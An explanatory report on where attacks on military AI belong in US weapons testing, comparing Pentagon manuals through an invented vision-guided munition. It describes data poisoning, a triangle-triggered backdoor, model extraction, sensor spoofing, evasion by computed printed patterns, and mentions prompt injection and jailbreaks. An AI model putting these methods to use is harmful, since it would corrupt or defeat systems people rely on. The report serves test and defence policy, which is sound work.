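# Whether attacks on military AI belong to cyber testing or to operational effectiveness testing

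## How US weapons are tested and how AI can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning means deliberate attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and the study of those attacks. The US military now puts such systems into weapons. An enemy can corrupt the examples a system learns from, tamper with its files, send false signals to its sensors, or arrange the scene in front of its camera so that it gives a wrong answer. Before the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) buys a weapon in quantity, different teams test whether it works in combat and whether it stands up to attack. Attacks on AI could belong to cyber testing, in which specialists try to break into a weapon's computers and networks, or to operational effectiveness testing, in which ordinary troops try to carry out a mission with the weapon against a realistic enemy. They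 could also be treated as a form of electronic warfare or given their own kind of test.

### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

Developmental testing comes first. The contractor and the program manager (the official responsible for the weapon's cost, schedule and performance) use it to find out whether the design meets its technical requirements while changes are still cheap. The Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees this work, and that office has recently written rules for newer kinds of system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act on their own, and the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since February 25, 2026, covers computer attack. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reports that the cyber requirement applies from early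 research through software updates after fielding.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction now in force, requires operational tests to use a production or near-production version of the weapon, typical military users, and conditions that resemble combat, including an enemy. Each military department has an independent operational test agency that reports directly to the service's chief, not to the officials buying the weapon. The Army has its Test and Evaluation Command, the Air Force has its Operational Test and Evaluation Center, and the Navy and Marine Corps have equivalents. The contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in a real deployment, so engineers who know the weapon's quirks can't help it pass.

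An operational test agency may hold several such events for one weapon. Early events can rely on design documents and developmental data alone, and later ones can test pre-production weapons in the field. The most important is initial operational test and evaluation, a field test with trained operators that informs the decision to go to full-rate production. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing*, a guide for Pentagon buyers that still quotes an older instruction, the services review the developmental results before that event begins. Follow-on tests come after modifications, new missions or new threats. The Department wants follow-on tests to be "more dynamic" for AI-enabled systems because those systems keep changing after troops receive them.

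Live fire testing used to mean firing the munitions a vehicle would meet in combat at a complete vehicle loaded with its own fuel and explosives, or firing a new munition at a realistic target. Since December 2024 the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) has extended it to cyber and electromagnetic threats, so a "live" threat may now be malicious code. The program manager picks the organisations that do this testing, so they are less independent of the program than an operational test agency is. The Secretary can waive testing of the whole, combat-loaded system if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, provided the program has another way to evaluate the system.

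The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational and live fire testing for the Secretary of Defense and for Congress. The Pentagon abbreviates both the post and the office to DOT&E. For weapons on a published oversight list, operational testing cannot start until the Director approves the plan. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The office will therefore have fewer people to read the results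 of tests of attacks on AI, whichever team runs them.

### The verdicts

An operational test ends in judgements under four headings. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the weapon can carry out its missions when the enemy interferes, other users crowd the airwaves, and regulations limit what the unit may do. Because the definition concerns the unit, a weapon can meet its full specification and still be judged ineffective if its crew cannot carry out their missions with it. Operational suitability covers everything needed to keep the weapon in use in the field: reliability, maintenance, spare parts, safety, training, and the controls.

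Survivability is the degree to which a system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Evaluators divide it into susceptibility (whether the enemy can engage the system), vulnerability (how badly an attack would damage it) and recoverability. Lethality is the degree to which a weapon disables or destroys its target, and evaluators also count the damage to anything nearby.

These categories overlap. The Department of Defense has evaluators judge effectiveness "while taking into equal consideration survivability and lethality effects", and its instruction notes that the lethality of many systems depends on what they must do to survive. Suppose a munition misses a tank because the enemy interfered with its guidance. The crew did not complete its mission, which counts against effectiveness. The tank is intact, which looks like a failure of lethality, and the guidance did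 not withstand an attack, which is a matter of survivability. The definitions don't settle which category the miss belongs in, and that is a large part of why careful people can disagree about where attacks on AI belong.

### The two cyber assessments

Cyber testing is already part of operational testing, and it was added by comparing cyber attacks to older threats. On August 1, 2014, Michael Gilmore, then the Director, sent the test agencies DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014). He opened the memorandum by equating the cyber threat with the missile, artillery, aviation and electronic warfare threats that testers had represented for decades, and he told the agencies to treat cyber attackers with the same rigour. He also replaced a "six-step" process from earlier guidance with two phases.

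In the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, or cooperative assessment, a team of penetration testers works openly. The team reads the system's documents, inspects the hardware, interviews the people who run it, scans it with automated tools, tries to crack its passwords and exploits the weaknesses it finds. It works in the intended operating environment with representative operators, and aims to list every significant weakness and the risk each one poses. For every technique, the team records the starting point, the time it took, whether it worked and how hard it was. Difficulty ranges from "low", which an untrained amateur could manage, to "high", which takes the training and resources of a state. The agencies should then share the findings so that the program can make repairs.

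In the adversarial assessment, a cyber red team certified by the National Security Agency plays the enemy and tries to harm a representative mission, which a unit carries out with its usual network traffic and defenders. The red team may use findings from the cooperative assessment if it has too little opportunity for its own reconnaissance. The test agency measures the damage to the mission and how long the defenders take to notice each intrusion, deal with it and restore what the unit lost. Gilmore wanted the damage "expressed in terms of performance parameters already being used" to judge the system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability, which for a munition would be something like the share of targets hit. Where direct measurement is not feasible, independent experts rate the effect as minor, major or severe. If the red team cannot get in, or the system is too fragile to attack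 for real, the testers can issue a "white card", a simulated event to which the unit must respond as though the break-in had happened.

Every system with a two-way data connection to an outside network, direct or indirect, had to go through both phases. For other systems, the test agency worked out how much testing to do and the Director's office approved it, case by case. Loading data from a USB device was enough to require some cyber testing.

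The two phases outlasted the memorandum. Its April 2018 successor kept them, as DOT&E (2018) explained in guidance to testers. The Department of Defense cancelled that successor in December 2024 and moved its subject into the manual on survivability and lethality, which includes both cooperative and adversarial tests. OPTEVFOR (2025), the Navy's operational test force, still lists both assessments under their old names in its October 2025 cyber handbook.

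Gilmore's purpose in 2014 was to find out whether a unit could still support its missions, and he wrote that he would use the results, in part, to determine effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Cyber testing therefore entered operational testing as another source of evidence for the same verdicts, so cyber testing and effectiveness testing overlap. His minimum list of things to check covers accounts, passwords, audit records, software updates, firewalls and backups, but not training data or the answers a model gives. A team could therefore complete the checklist on an AI-enabled weapon and learn nothing about the AI.

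### Four ways to attack a model

A model here is a program that gets its rules from examples. Engineers give it many pictures with labels such as "tank" or "truck", adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and install it in the weapon. Attackers can target the examples, the numbers, or the pictures that reach the model once it is in use. The main official terms come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and they do not always match those researchers use.

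Evasion is giving a trained model an input designed to produce a wrong output. This does not damage the model, but rules that work well on ordinary pictures give the wrong answer on this one. The Department of Defense defines evasion broadly, as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, either to bypass its intended function or to make it produce inaccurate results. Under this definition, evasion includes putting out a canvas dummy to fool an image-recognition system as well as using a mathematically computed pattern.

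Data poisoning is the corruption of data that developers use to train, validate or test a model. A model trained on poisoned data fails because it has learned something false. Poisoned test data make a bad model look good, which is partly why an independent test set is valuable. This is a collection of images that the developer never sees and that shares nothing with the training set. It can expose a poisoned model, but only if it contains the kind of image that the model gets wrong.

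Extraction is learning a model's contents or behaviour by querying it or by stealing information about it. It does not cause a miss by itself, but it makes later failures more likely because an enemy with a good copy of the model can try out evasions in private until one works. The official glossary instead defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which is an everyday use of AI, not an attack. Its entry for "interrogation", querying an AI system to obtain information, is closer to what researchers mean by extraction.

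Sensor spoofing is feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. The model or other software that depends on the sensor then works correctly but reaches a wrong result because its input is false. The glossary has no entry for sensor spoofing.

### One munition, five attacks

An invented munition serves as an example. It flies by satellite navigation to an area its crew has chosen, points a camera at the ground and passes the pictures to a model that recognises armoured vehicles. When the model's score for "tank" passes a set threshold, the munition dives on the vehicle. A contractor supplied the training images, and maintainers load new versions of the model from a laptop. The enemy has five ways to attack the munition.

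1. An agent slips mislabelled images into the contractor's training set. Pictures of one type of enemy tank carry the label "truck", and the finished model passes that tank by. This is data poisoning.
2. An intruder gets into the maintenance laptop and alters the model file, so that the munition flies with a model its makers never trained. None of the four terms fits well. The official definition of poisoning covers data, and here the data were clean; it is ordinary computer tampering in which the tampered file happens to be a model.
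3. A transmitter sends a false satellite-navigation signal, and the munition arrives over the wrong field. The model works perfectly there. It finds nothing, or it finds a vehicle that the crew never meant to attack. This is sensor spoofing.
4. Enemy troops inflate a decoy tank and park the real one under trees. The model reports a tank, and the munition destroys a bag of air.
5. Enemy troops cover a real tank with a printed pattern. An engineer has computed the pattern against a copy of the model, changing the colours a little at a time in whichever direction lowered the score for "tank", until the score fell below the threshold. A human observer would see a tank under a garish sheet. This is evasion, and the copy of the model probably came from extraction.

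After any of the five attacks, the crew has used up a munition and hit nothing or the wrong thing. If an attack cuts the munition's hit rate from nine tanks in ten to four, the commander has the same problem whether the cause was a bad label, a bad file, a bad signal, a balloon or a sheet. He could not always tell which it was from a single flight.

The testers, though, would divide the five attacks among themselves. The altered file is the easiest to assign, since Gilmore's rules already covered any system that takes in data by physical means. A cooperative team would examine the laptop, and a red team might try to reach the munition through it. The false navigation signal would go to electronic warfare specialists, who have the transmitters and test ranges. The decoy needs no specialist, because an operational test agency can have the opposing force put out decoys and see what the munition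 does, and nobody would call that a cyber test.

The mislabelled images are harder to find. Operational cyber testers examine the weapon and the systems that exchange data with it, which may not include the contractor's image store by the time they arrive. Developmental testers or the contractor's own staff have the best chance of finding the bad labels. An operational test agency with independent images might notice that the munition keeps missing one type of tank without learning that an attacker had caused it.

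The printed pattern doesn't clearly belong to any one group of testers. It is an object on the battlefield, like the decoy, which suggests the operational test agency. It targets a calculation inside a computer, which suggests the cyber team, although the enemy never touches the computer during the attack. Electronic warfare testers could also take it, because it works through light reaching a camera, and light is electromagnetic energy. Making a good pattern requires someone who can train and attack models, a skill that a team built around network intrusion or radio jamming may never have needed.

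## Where the Pentagon's current manuals put attacks on AI

Three Pentagon manuals contain rules on attacks on AI, and they differ on where such attacks belong. The Director's office issued two of them on December 9, 2024. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 (the AI manual) covers testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Manual 5000.99 (the survivability manual) applies to everything the department buys through its acquisition system, with or without AI. The third is the Department of War's February 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing, Manual 5000.103.

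### What the AI manual requires

The plainest statement on the subject is paragraph 3.4 of the AI manual, which requires live fire testing of an AI-enabled system to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider how AI has enlarged the attack surface (the parts of a system that an attacker can reach), including the data, the model and the sensing. On its own, this paragraph would put attacks on AI in live fire testing, alongside missiles and malicious code.

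The list is imprecise, though. It presents counter-AI as one of five techniques, although poisoning and evasion are presumably examples of it, and the glossary doesn't define the term. A team could also carry out interrogation and extraction exactly as the glossary defines them without attacking anything. The drafters surely meant attacks, but a program office short of money could defend the literal reading.

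Evasion matters most for the printed pattern, but the official definition is broad enough to include dummies as well as computed patterns. A team testing the example munition could inflate a rubber tank, watch the munition dive on it, and report that the test had included evasion, without anyone on the team knowing how to attack a model. Paragraph 3.4 sets no minimum number of attacks and does not specify how much the imagined enemy knows about the model.

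Paragraph 3.1, which covers both operational and live fire testing, also includes attacks. It lists robustness against adversarial inputs alongside accuracy, precision and recall as a measure of model performance. Accuracy is the share of all the model's answers that are right. Precision is the share of the things it calls tanks that are tanks, and recall is the share of the real tanks that it finds. Invented figures for the example munition show how attacks affect these measures. The model looks at ten tanks and ten trucks, finds nine of the tanks and mistakes one truck for a tank. Printed patterns cut the tanks it finds to four. With ten added decoys instead of the patterns, it mistakes nine of the decoys for tanks.

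| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Printed patterns | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Ten decoys | 63% | 47% | 90% |

Accuracy falls by about the same amount under both attacks, so a report of accuracy alone would not distinguish a munition that flies past tanks from one that strikes balloons. The patterns show up as lower recall and the decoys as lower precision. The manual defines all three scores but not robustness, so a program could define it as the fall in recall under one pattern, the worst fall over a thousand patterns, or the area of the tank that the enemy has to cover before the model fails.

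Robustness has a second meaning in the same manual. The independent test set must include examples unlike the training data, to show that the model copes with "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". It must also allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs". Snow, dust and a dirty lens fit that description. An image an engineer has computed to defeat this model isn't spurious or erroneous in the ordinary sense, and a developer could build a large and varied independent test set that contains no such images.

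The manual's wording is weaker for tests of the model by itself, where testers "may" track its security and stability under adversarial attack. Once the model is inside the weapon, they "must" evaluate the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities, but the passage does not mention attacks. A tester could still argue that attacks on the model alone are required, because paragraph 3.4 makes attacks compulsory for the weapon as a whole and live fire testing starts with components. That argument is stronger than the one a contractor could make from the weaker wording, that these attacks are optional.

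Operational test agencies get no list of attacks like the one for live fire testers. Paragraph 3.3 requires them to consider security when they judge effectiveness and suitability, and its example is "minimizing vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace". An officer who planned an operational test from that paragraph would call in a cyber red team but would find nothing there about attacks that use a printed sheet. The agencies must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. That assessment could catch an attack that no one had named, because a crew that notices its munitions flying past tanks can switch to another weapon.

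Paragraph 4.1 also mentions poisoning. It requires plans for both kinds of test to account for features of the operating environment that could push a system outside its expected limits, and its examples are "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning, hallucinations". Poisoning fits oddly here because the glossary classes it as an attack, so it can't be inadvertent, and because for the example munition it happens in a contractor's office, long before anyone reaches the operating environment. The passage makes more sense for a system that keeps learning in the field, where an enemy could feed it misleading examples. For other systems, it still requires planners of both kinds of test to consider bad data.

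The word "hallucinations" is also odd. The glossary defines it as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which is a failing of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures. But the manual excludes generative AI, along with reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and "other advanced types". The Department of Defense intends to add them when test procedures mature. The rules concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the munition's does. Paragraph 3.4 therefore doesn't cover a planning aid built on a language model, even if an enemy could easily mislead it.

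### Whether "AI-based threats" means attacks on AI

Paragraph 3.4 refers live fire testers to the survivability manual for procedures. That manual's own list of threats includes kinetic threats (things that hit or explode), cyber threats, threats in the electromagnetic spectrum, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The final entry covers other relevant threats and targets, "including, but not limited to", AI-based threats and data storage targets. The phrase "AI-based threats", which the glossary doesn't define, also appears among the enemy actions that operational test agencies should portray and among the kinds of expertise that a test planning group should have.

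The phrase could mean threats that use AI, such as a drone that picks its own targets, or threats to AI, such as the printed pattern. Ordinary English favours the first reading, since a space-based weapon is a weapon in space. The list of enemy actions in which it appears also supports that reading, because it includes red teams, directed energy weapons and chemical agents, all things an enemy would use to attack. The Director's office also used different terms for harm to American AI, "adversarial AI/data attacks" elsewhere in this manual and "counter-AI techniques" in the AI manual of the same day.

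Two points support the wider reading. The survivability manual, to which paragraph 3.4 sends testers, has only one category of threat with AI in its name. Threats that use AI and attacks on AI also overlap, because an engineer who computes a pattern against a copy of the model is using AI to attack AI. Still, the category more likely means threats that use AI.

Testers can include the printed pattern without relying on the phrase, because the entry is open-ended. They may have more trouble with the rule that operational test agencies represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". If no intelligence organisation has validated the use of printed patterns against this class of weapon, the program can argue for leaving them out. A tester could cite the advice that planners consider whole families of threats when they lack detail on specific ones, but that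 advice applies to the risk assessment, not to the design of the operational test.

Attacks on AI do appear by name in the risk assessment. Before testing, a team breaks the mission into its critical functions, lists the ways an enemy could get at each, and works out attack scenarios with recommendations for repairs and tests. To help with this, the survivability manual includes a table of attack surface elements. The entry for AI and machine learning lists adversarial attacks, with data poisoning as the example, and the "susceptibility of altered analytics", which it doesn't explain. Most of the neighbouring entries concern computer security, including cloud services, software factories, network interfaces and the supply chain. The team only has to "consider" the attacks in the AI entry, so whether poisoning leads to a test depends on what the team concludes about the mission.

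Testers writing a plan will find specific entries for kinetic, cyber, and spectrum threats, as well as chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear ones, but none for AI. They can describe the printed pattern under the general heading, which calls for every attack technique with its conditions and objectives, or they can use the cyber entry. The cyber entry partly fits, because one of its starting conditions is an attacker with neither physical nor logical access to the system, which describes enemy troops with a printed sheet. But it then moves on to scanning for flaws listed in the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalogue of known software weaknesses, and such a scan wouldn't show that a model misreads a certain arrangement of colours.

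### Enemy countermeasures as a question of lethality

The survivability manual also covers the sheet over the tank under rules that are not about AI. Planners of lethality tests must evaluate how enemy countermeasures, defences and tactics affect the weapon. They must also evaluate the effect of signature management, which means controlling how visible a vehicle is to sensors. Camouflage nets do this, and so does a printed pattern designed against a particular sensor and model.

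The glossary of the parent instruction, *DoDI 5000.98* (Department of Defense, 2024), supports this placement. It lists decoys among the ways a system can avoid an engagement, and its definition of lethality includes the effect of the enemy's susceptibility. An enemy crew that hides its tank from the munition's AI model therefore lowers the munition's lethality, whatever technique it uses.

The attack would fall under a different heading if it targeted a different system. Suppose an American armoured vehicle used a camera and a model to spot incoming drones, and the enemy printed a similar pattern on its drones. The mathematics would be the same, but the failure would expose the vehicle to attack and count against its survivability. Both headings fall within live fire testing, so paragraph 3.4 can cover either case.

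Live fire testing also overlaps with operational testing. The survivability manual requires adversarial tests to be part of operational tests or of integrated tests, which serve several groups of testers at once. It allows the same for end-to-end lethality tests. The operational test agency then has to evaluate how survivability and lethality affect effectiveness, and it consolidates the live fire organisations' findings in its report. Evasion therefore remains part of operational testing even though the Director's office put it under live fire testing. A single flight against a tank under a printed sheet could provide evidence on both lethality and effectiveness.

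### The 2026 cyber manual

The Department of War's manual on cyber developmental testing has a similar table of attack surface elements, with a more specific AI entry. It lists poisoning of training data and of "model parameter data", altered analytics, and model extraction attacks for teams to consider. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, so "model parameter data" covers the altered file on the maintenance laptop. The glossary defines poisoning as deliberate and malicious contamination of data to compromise an AI system, without limiting it to training, validation and test data as the AI manual does. The manual also uses "model extraction" as researchers do, to mean an attack on the model.

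The entry doesn't mention evasion. This fits the manual's definition of a cyberspace threat, which acts through an information system by means such as unauthorised access or denial of service. Enemy troops with the sheet do none of those things. The words "other attacks" leave a little room for a team to try patterns, but a team could also complete the whole entry without ever showing the model a misleading picture.

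None of the test types in the catalogue is designed for AI, though some come close. Supply chain tests look for weak points among suppliers, which for the munition would include the company that labelled the images. Threat hunting involves searching software for planted code, and the catalogue mentions automatically feeding a system random inputs to set off hidden triggers. The same method could help against a poisoned model that behaves normally until it sees a certain mark, although random inputs may never include that mark. Testers can also combine a cyber attack with an ordinary performance test, so a team could alter the model file and then count how many tanks the munition still finds.

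The cyber manual covers a wider range of AI than the AI manual does. It applies to all the department's systems, has no exclusion for generative AI, and gives natural language processing as an example of AI. The planning aid built on a language model therefore has to go through cyber developmental testing, where the team should consider poisoning and extraction, even though the AI manual has no procedures for testing the aid. An enemy's attack on such a system through a cleverly worded message falls into the same gap as the printed pattern.

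The Department of War states that cyber developmental testing does not replace operational testing or survivability and lethality testing, and requires its data to inform both. However, the documents are poorly cross-referenced. The cyber manual's reference list omits both December 2024 manuals and their parent instruction, and cites a 2020 instruction on test and evaluation instead. For survivability and lethality, the manual refers readers to the statutes. The parent instruction's reference list gives the AI manual the number 5000.97, but the cyber manual's references list an instruction on digital engineering under that number.

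### The five attacks under the three manuals

Applied to the example munition, the rules give these results.

| Attack | AI manual | Survivability manual | Cyber manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | Live fire testing; both kinds of test plan | Attack surface, as data poisoning | Poisoning of training data |
| Altered model file | Attack surface; no technique named | Cyber threat | Poisoning of model parameters |
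| False navigation signal | Probably outside | Electromagnetic threat | Possibly, as a cyber attack through the spectrum |
| Decoy tank | Evasion, on the broad definition | Enemy countermeasure, under lethality | Not listed |
| Printed pattern | Evasion; robustness of the model | Enemy countermeasure, under lethality | Not listed |

The false navigation signal probably falls outside the AI manual, because the manual's definition of the attack surface covers sensing by the AI's own components. The munition's model takes only images as input, and the navigation receiver feeds a different part of the weapon. If the model also used the munition's position to decide what to look for, the manual would cover the false signal.

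The mislabelled images and the altered file have a clear place in cyber developmental testing, early enough for the contractor to retrain the model cheaply. Testing the printed pattern depends on someone applying the 2024 manuals to it. This could happen before the weapon is finished, because live fire testing should begin with components and prototypes. A team could put printed patterns in front of the munition's camera on a laboratory bench before any flight test. The rules allow this but don't require it at that stage.

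### What each program has to decide

For a weapon like the example munition, live fire testing must include poisoning and evasion, both kinds of test plan must account for malicious poisoning, and the results must reach the people who judge effectiveness. The Director can approve exceptions for systems on the oversight list. Beyond these requirements, the program and its testers have a great deal of discretion.

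A program's own requirements determine how bad a result is acceptable. None of the three manuals sets a pass mark for a model under attack, and the AI manual refers to performance metrics that come from those requirements. If the requirement for the munition is nine tanks in ten, with no mention of an enemy who interferes with the pictures, evaluators have no threshold for judging a fall to four in ten under printed patterns. They could still call the munition ineffective, because effectiveness depends on carrying out the mission against opposition.

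Testers also decide how much the simulated enemy knows. The Department of Defense tells test organisations to work with the program manager on contracts that give them the training data, trained parameters and training methods, so that they can check the developer's results. With the parameters, a tester can compute patterns to fool the weapon's actual model, which is a harsh test because a real enemy may have only a rough copy. A tester who builds an imitation model from public images runs a gentler test, but may miss a weakness that a well-informed enemy would find. The manual doesn't specify which approach to use, and the two could give very different hit rates for the same munition.

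Programs must also decide when to test again. The manual acknowledges that training the same model twice on the same data can produce two different models. A pattern that defeated last year's version may therefore fail against this year's, and one that failed last year may now work. The program manager must set the criteria that trigger new testing after troops receive the weapon, and the test strategy must identify the measures to re-evaluate as the system and the threat change. If the system is updated every month, repeating the attacks each time would be expensive. A program could reasonably repeat them only after large changes, but it would then have to define what counts as large.

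Two programs could buy the same munition, test it very differently, and both follow the rules. One flies it against an inflatable tank, checks the contractor's records for signs of tampering with the training images, and reports both under live fire testing. The other obtains the model's parameters, uses them to design patterns meant to fool it, puts the printed patterns on real vehicles in an operational test, and repeats this after every retraining. For weapons on its list, the manuals let the Director's office reject the first plan as inadequate, but they don't give a standard the program could have used to know that beforehand.

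## The case for treating attacks on AI as cyber testing

Programs would have less discretion if attacks on AI belonged to cyber testing. Cyber testers already have a catalogue of attacks, certified red teams, and a rule that each weakness must be tracked and retested after a repair. Supporters of this view, many of whom work in computer security, also argue that a model is software, that its training data is part of its supply chain, and that corrupting either one damages something cybersecurity exists to protect.

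### Integrity and the supply chain

Cybersecurity specialists protect three properties of information: confidentiality (only authorised people can see it), integrity (nobody has improperly changed it) and availability (users can get it when they need it). The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* applies all three to AI, including a model's training data, inputs and outputs. The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer (CIO), who is responsible for the department's networks and computer security, issued the guide in July 2025.

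The altered file on the maintenance laptop is the simplest case. An intruder who changes it makes the munition do something its makers never intended, just as he would by changing the code that steers its fins. The mislabelled images work without anyone touching the munition. The model's internal numbers come from those images, so a false label affects the weapon's behaviour much as a false line of code would.

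The CIO's guide lists poisoned datasets among the supply chain threats that come with buying AI, along with compromised hardware and commercial products. Suppliers should meet the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system. For the example munition, the program would write security requirements into its contract with the company that labels the images and keep records of where each batch came from. A bad batch of labels can enter a weapon in much the same way as a counterfeit circuit board, which defence contractors already have to worry about.

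The best practical argument for this position concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Suppose the agent in the contractor's office adds pictures of tanks with a white triangle on the turret, all labelled "truck". The finished munition still finds unmarked tanks normally and passes every flight test. In wartime the enemy paints white triangles on its tanks. Flight testers could have caught this only by guessing the triangle, but a check of who had added images to the training set might have caught it early. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, warn that typical evaluations can miss backdoors because the bad behaviour appears only under specific conditions.

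Attacks on machine learning also have a long history in computer security. Researchers demonstrated evasion attacks on spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The first poisoning attacks, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, and poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Computer security specialists were studying these attacks well before anyone printed a pattern to hide an object from a camera.

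### Who classes attacks on AI as cyber attacks

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. They sort attacks by what the attacker wants: an availability breakdown, an integrity violation or a privacy compromise. These correspond to the three properties of cybersecurity, though researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where security specialists say "confidentiality". Extraction is a privacy compromise because it reveals the model. Poisoning and evasion can both be integrity violations, because either can make a system give the answers an attacker wants, so the printed pattern falls into the same category as the mislabelled images.

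The classification by Vassilev and colleagues supports the cyber position only in part. It distinguishes between attacks that exploit the way models learn from data and those that "more closely resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks", such as attacks on the computers that host a model. They leave the traditional attacks to existing taxonomies. They use cybersecurity's categories of harm but don't claim that an ordinary cyber team could carry out or find every attack on a model. Their guidance is also voluntary, and its classification doesn't determine who should test a weapon.

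The attack catalogue is the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems (ATLAS), from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The Department of Defense describes it as a living collection of tactics and techniques, based on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The CIO's guide relies heavily on ATLAS, and a test team could use it to write a plan without inventing its own list of threats.

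Some of the ATLAS cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe resemble the preparation of a printed pattern. Researchers got past the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint by training their own copy of its model and using what they learned to attack the real one. Others evaded a malware detector made by Cylance. These were researchers' demonstrations against security products that examine emails, files and network traffic. A catalogue entry about an email filter would help a tester plan the steps of an attack on the munition, but it wouldn't help her judge whether a printed sheet still works in rain, from above, at the munition's diving speed.

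The CIO's guide turns the classification into a procedure. It divides an AI system into the model and the "infrastructure layer", the hardware and software that hosts the model. An authorising official has to approve the infrastructure before anyone may operate the system. The model doesn't need its own approval, but it needs a cybersecurity assessment, and the results go into the same package of evidence. The guide explicitly requires weapon systems to go through this process.

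The recommended safeguards for developing a model include penetration testing, records of where data came from, and automatic checks that files have not changed. The guide divides what it calls model poisoning into three techniques: adding new data, changing existing data or labels, and altering the learning process or the model itself. It therefore covers both the agent's false labels and the intruder's altered file.

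It also contains the rule on tracking and retesting. If a scan of the infrastructure finds a serious weakness, administrators repair it, and the people who built the model then retest the model to make sure the repair hasn't made it worse. If nobody can repair the weakness, the authorising official can refuse to let the system operate, or accept the risk and record it in a plan of action and milestones. This gives a program more procedure than the 2024 manuals do. A named official has to accept the remaining risk in writing, whereas the AI manual leaves the program manager to set the criteria for new tests.

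However, most of the document is guidance that organisations can adapt. A new model on an approved system usually needs only an assessment to show that it doesn't add unacceptable risk, not a new authorisation. If a munition's model changes every month, each update could pass with a fairly light review. The Department of Defense also states that the guide sets no expectations for an AI system's performance. It says performance figures should inform authorising officials' decisions, but the officials are not responsible for model performance.

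The department has since changed its wider approach to cyber risk. In September 2025 it announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, whose tenets include threat-informed testing and reusing assessments across systems (Department of War, 2025). The DoD CIO library lists the AI guide under the department's new name.

Congress also treated AI security as a cyber matter in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to put a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy in place within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and to report on the department's current practices by August 31, 2026. The policy must address threats specific to AI, such as model tampering, model extraction, supply chain attacks, and model serialization attacks, in which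 an attacker hides harmful code in a saved model file so that it runs when someone loads the file.

The list of examples omits decoys and evasion of image-recognition systems but includes adversarial prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are ways of wording an input so that a language model ignores its instructions or safety training. As with the printed pattern, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and gives it a misleading input. Supporters of the cyber position could therefore argue that Congress has already accepted input attacks as cybersecurity. The argument is reasonable because the list is open-ended, though the examples suggest that the drafters were thinking mainly of language models.

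The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) contains the clearest statement of the supply chain argument. Congress ordered a security framework for AI that the department buys, and listed data poisoning as a supply chain risk alongside counterfeit parts. The framework covers model weights (parameters), training data, source code and even the software that evaluates whether the system is trustworthy. As far as possible, it must extend existing cybersecurity schemes, including the one the department uses to certify its contractors' computer security. The Secretary must then require contractors to follow it, by changing the procurement rules or by similar means. For the example munition, that could put a legal duty on the company that stores the images.

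But Congress did not assign all assessment of AI to cyber specialists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the act has separate subtitles for cybersecurity and AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028. Even the Pentagon's David McKeown, whose job was to write the department's cyber guidance, said of AI that there were "a lot of concerns there that are not cybersecurity", according to Federal News Network.

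### How few poisoned examples are enough

The supply chain argument is more urgent if a small amount of bad data can do serious damage. Early evidence came from language models, which learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others argued that an attacker could realistically tamper with some of this text. Souly and colleagues summarise the finding as follows: an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads), which would poison about 0.27% of one dataset commonly used to train language models.

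Souly and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents instead of their percentage of the training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

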